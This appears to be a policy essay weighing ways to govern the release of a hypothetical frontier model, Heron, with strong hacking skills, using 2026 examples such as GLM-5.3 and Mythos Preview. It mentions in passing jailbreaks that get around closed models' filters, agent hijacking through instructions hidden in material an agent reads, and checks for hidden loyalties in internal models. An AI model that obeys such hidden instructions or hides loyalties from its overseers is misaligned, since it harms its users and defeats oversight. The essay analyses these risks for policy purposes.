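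A staged release reduces risk only if something useful happens between the stages, such as software repairs or tests that could lead the developer to cancel the release. The framework, which Zhipu co-wrote, offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. It does not analyse the risk of loss of control, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. The framework is voluntary, so a foreign developer that ignored it could publish a model equal to Heron on 1 June without breaking any rule.

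Tiers could leave the most capable models closed permanently. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too capable for any tier to be safe, which would leave most of the world without them. A better technical method could prevent this. Some researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during training, so that a developer could publish the rest. The company could then release Heron without its hacking skills. But they have shown this only at small scale, and other methods of removing knowledge have failed after an attacker trained the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

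### Tests for every capable model

Amodei wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. A government tester, rather than the company, would then decide whether Heron could be sold or put on the internet. CSET quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng's objection to an earlier proposal to license large models. He said firms that would "prefer not to have to compete with open source" were trying to persuade politicians that AI was dangerous enough to require licences.

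This complaint is mainly about the results of the tests, not their cost, since Alibaba could afford them and Amodei would exempt small developers. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model if test attackers, using it in the form the public would get, succeed in more than 20% of simulated break-ins. They succeed in 60% using the open version of Heron with its safeguards removed, and in 5% using the closed version with the company's filters in place. The same rule would then allow the closed version and forbid the open one.

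AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes a similar point about the law in general. Rules that assume developers keep custody of their models put open developers at a disadvantage. The essay would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost.

If the tests are accurate, the gap between 60% and 5% is a real difference in danger, and rules should account for it. But somebody might find a way around the filters the day after the test, as the government believed had happened with Claude Fable 5, and the 5% would no longer hold. A fair law would require retesting a closed model whenever a serious new jailbreak appeared, and would account for the chance that somebody steals the weights. Without those provisions, Ng's suspicion would be reasonable.

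Regulation could also favour open models. Özcan and colleagues worry that the EU's AI Act might subject closed models to rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones escape it. Government testers do not always favour domestic firms. CAISI, an American agency, reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably better than other open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in material it reads. But a tester that could forbid releases would come under more pressure than one that only publishes reports.

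Mandatory tests would move gatekeeping power from companies to the state and would not lower prices. They could reduce the danger of political domination if they covered the models companies use internally, because testers could then look for hidden loyalties. Tests required only at release would miss hidden loyalties in those internal models, as they would have missed OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face.

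The law would not bind a foreign developer with no business in the country. American officials could test the foreign model after 1 June, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and warn defenders, but they could not undo its release. For the same reason, the tests would protect incumbents mainly from other American developers. If officials blocked an open version of Heron, customers who wanted open weights could use the foreign model five months later.

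### A head start for defenders

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that governments could not stop dangerous abilities from spreading and should not try to do so indefinitely. She urged them to prepare during what she called the adaptation buffer, the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. In July 2026 AISI likewise urged defenders to act before the hacking abilities of current frontier models became available without the same safeguards.

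Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams. If Heron's developer did the same, software suppliers would start finding and repairing flaws on 1 January. Suppose that once a supplier has Heron, the number of flaws in its software that attackers can still exploit halves every month, as the supplier writes fixes and customers install them.

| What the company does with Heron | When criminals get Heron or its equal | Flaws still open on that day |
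|---|---|---|
| Publishes it at once | 1 January | 1,000 |
| Gives it to every supplier, and publishes it after two weeks | 15 January | About 730 |
| Gives it to every supplier, and never publishes it | 1 June | About 30 |
| Gives it to the suppliers responsible for 60% of the flaws, and never publishes it | 1 June | About 420 |
| Keeps it from everyone | 1 June | 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the rate of repair. If the number of open flaws halved every three months, about 315 would remain after five months, even with every supplier taking part. But some results do not depend on the exact rate. Secrecy alone achieves nothing in this example, because the company delays attackers and defenders equally. When some suppliers are left out, more time does little for their customers. A sixth month would remove only about ten more flaws in the fourth row.

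Fixes can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what was fixed. GLM-5.3-Flash has shown that a model can quickly turn known flaws into an exploit. Customers who install updates late may therefore be in more danger after a fix is released than before.

The actual head start was short and varied by skill. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that by mid-June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, tests by the security company Semgrep put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at finding flaws in code that testers pointed it to. GLM-5.3, which could also write exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview, became public in late August. Defenders therefore had about two months before another model came close at finding flaws, and less than five before one came close at exploiting them. They did not use the time well, at least in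 the United States. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said preparations were slowed by infighting in Washington and confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk.

A programme like Glasswing increases the developer's gatekeeping power, because the developer chooses who counts as a defender. The maker of a small hospital's record system may need Heron as much as Microsoft does but is less likely to get it. A public agency could choose the recipients instead, and could fund suppliers that lack the staff to act on what Heron finds. This can work without the foreign developer's participation. Defenders have until its release date to act, although they will not know that date in advance.

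When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it planned to give defenders a much shorter head start of two weeks. Besides testing the model with selected partners, it offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers asked. Axios reports that Zhipu claimed its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the core of Linux.

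The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article from the Italian technology company noze. If a supplier needs a week to write a fix and a hospital needs another month to install it, 11 days is enough time to write the fix but not to install it. By 2 September, people had downloaded the model's two versions more than 535,000 times in total.

GLM-5.3-Flash, with about 320 billion weights, has the plain MIT licence. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and needs at least ten H100s instead of Flash's five. Its licence is almost the same as MIT but adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use. Zhipu decides what the review covers.

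In practice the condition applies to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It gives Zhipu some gatekeeping power over them, but it doesn't block any route of proliferation. A ransomware gang can run the model on its own machines, and a small host can sell access without a review. Large cloud companies probably have the most staff to detect abuse by their customers, so if the purpose was safety, the review applies to the hosts that need it least. The purpose may have been partly commercial, since large hosts are also Zhipu's strongest competitors in selling access to its model.

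### Antitrust relief in exchange for open models

American developers want to work together against theft and distillation, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. They have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have approved each one. It says the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

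Heron would presumably fail the evaluation, and the company would publish something weaker. That model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the company's intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist but admits that their range may be narrow.

How narrow depends on whether a developer can make a model good at programming without also making it good at hacking, and the evidence from GLM-5.3 is mixed. On its model card, Zhipu calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected" as training increased. That suggests any open model good enough to win programmers away from Chinese models will also be good at hacking. But Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by practising in controlled environments. An American developer could leave out that practice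 and might get a safer model with little loss of programming skill. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

Scheduled releases would reduce market power in ordinary work more reliably than voluntary ones, but would do little about the price of Heron itself. The exemption could add to market power, because executives who meet to discuss distillation could also discuss prices, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already receive most of the money American companies spend on model APIs. The Justice Department or a court would have to monitor their agreements.

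The trade is unusual in addressing theft and distillation directly. If Anthropic closes the accounts of a company that is copying its model, that company can now try OpenAI. Shared warnings would make this harder. If the warnings added two months to the foreign developer's lag, criminals would get a model as capable as Heron on 1 August. If repairs halve the number of open flaws every month, the delay would hardly matter, because it would cut the flaws still open when criminals get the model from about 30 to 8. If repairs were three times slower, it would cut them from about 315 to 200, so the extra time helps most where defenders are slow.

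The arrangement does not need the foreign developer's cooperation, because the releases are meant to compete with its models, but American developers do have to want the exemption. A company that values secrecy more than cooperation can decline both the exemption and the releases, and then the public gets nothing.

### Sharing control without sharing weights

People hope that opening models will bring outside scrutiny, faster progress, and less centralised control. Seger and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to get these benefits without publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. A developer has many options between keeping a model closed and letting the public download it, such as giving researchers special access, hosting the model for others, or releasing it in stages.

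The company that makes Heron could let university researchers study the model's internal calculations on the company's servers. Researchers with access to the models the company uses internally could also check them for hidden loyalties. An outside body could decide which requests Heron refuses and hear appeals against refusals. Appeals would have helped the Hugging Face staff whose requests the closed models turned down, provided somebody answered within hours. If the body's decisions were binding, the company would lose much of its gatekeeping power, but it would still set prices unless the body could set them too.

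The company would still hold the only legitimate copies, which prevents proliferation through open release but not through theft, distillation or independent development. Users would also depend on someone else's promise. Astral Codex Ten argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. A hospital with a seat on Heron's governing body could still lose Heron overnight if the government ordered it switched off, as happened with Fable 5, while a hospital with its own copy of a weaker model would keep it. Most hospitals would probably want to own a model for daily work and also have a say in how the company runs the best one.

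Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article. This is consistent with the 2023 paper, whose objection was only to opening some highly capable models.

After 1 June, the outside body's decisions would matter less, because a customer who disliked them could run the foreign model, which would have no governing body. The same is true of the company's own refusals today, so open weights abroad limit whoever controls Heron, whether a chief executive or an elected council.

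### Resilience instead of restriction

Some people would stop trying to control who has dangerous models and instead work on making attacks fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that keeping AI from spreading would require intrusive controls, concentrate power, and leave society badly exposed if the controls failed. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks do damage, such as in software, email systems and laboratories.

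Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed something similar in 2023 under the name "defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up work on technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease, and to prefer those that work without a central authority.

Early evidence made this approach look safe. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes a review that found very little sign that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. In one case, MIT researchers had warned that open models could provide information useful for biological attacks, but the same information was on Wikipedia. No open-weight model could write a browser exploit at the time, so the review is weak evidence about GLM-5.3. The argument for resilience holds even if models are harmful, because it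 assumes only that they will spread anyway.

Under this approach the company could publish Heron on 1 January, and the foreign developer's plans would hardly matter. Customers would gain an alternative at the frontier, which would reduce market and gatekeeping power more than any of the other arrangements, but none of the routes of proliferation would be closed. Public money for repairs would not reduce the 1,000 flaws open on the first day, but if it made the number halve every week instead of every month, about 50 would remain on 31 January instead of 500.

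Governments therefore have to build resilience before the model arrives, and a head start gives them time. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that bodies such as NATO's Cyber Defence Centre work with the safety institutes to learn early what new models can do. Preparing for biological weapons takes years, much longer than any capability lag testers have measured, so the resilience approach is better suited to software.

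Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer at Mozilla, argues against restriction on different grounds in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* He says that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the criminals Amodei worries about were never customers. He adds that most of the laboratories publishing the best open weights are largely beyond Washington's reach. He is right about the foreign laboratories but wrong about customers in several known cases, since Anthropic found a suspected Chinese state hacking group and people working on dangerous biology among its own users.

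Besides defence, Buterin suggested in 2025 that, as a last resort, the chips in large data centres should stop working unless several international bodies regularly authorised them to continue. Governments could then cut the world's AI computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency. This would bind a foreign developer only if its chips had the same mechanism. According to noze, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 and published instructions for running it on Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, on the same day.
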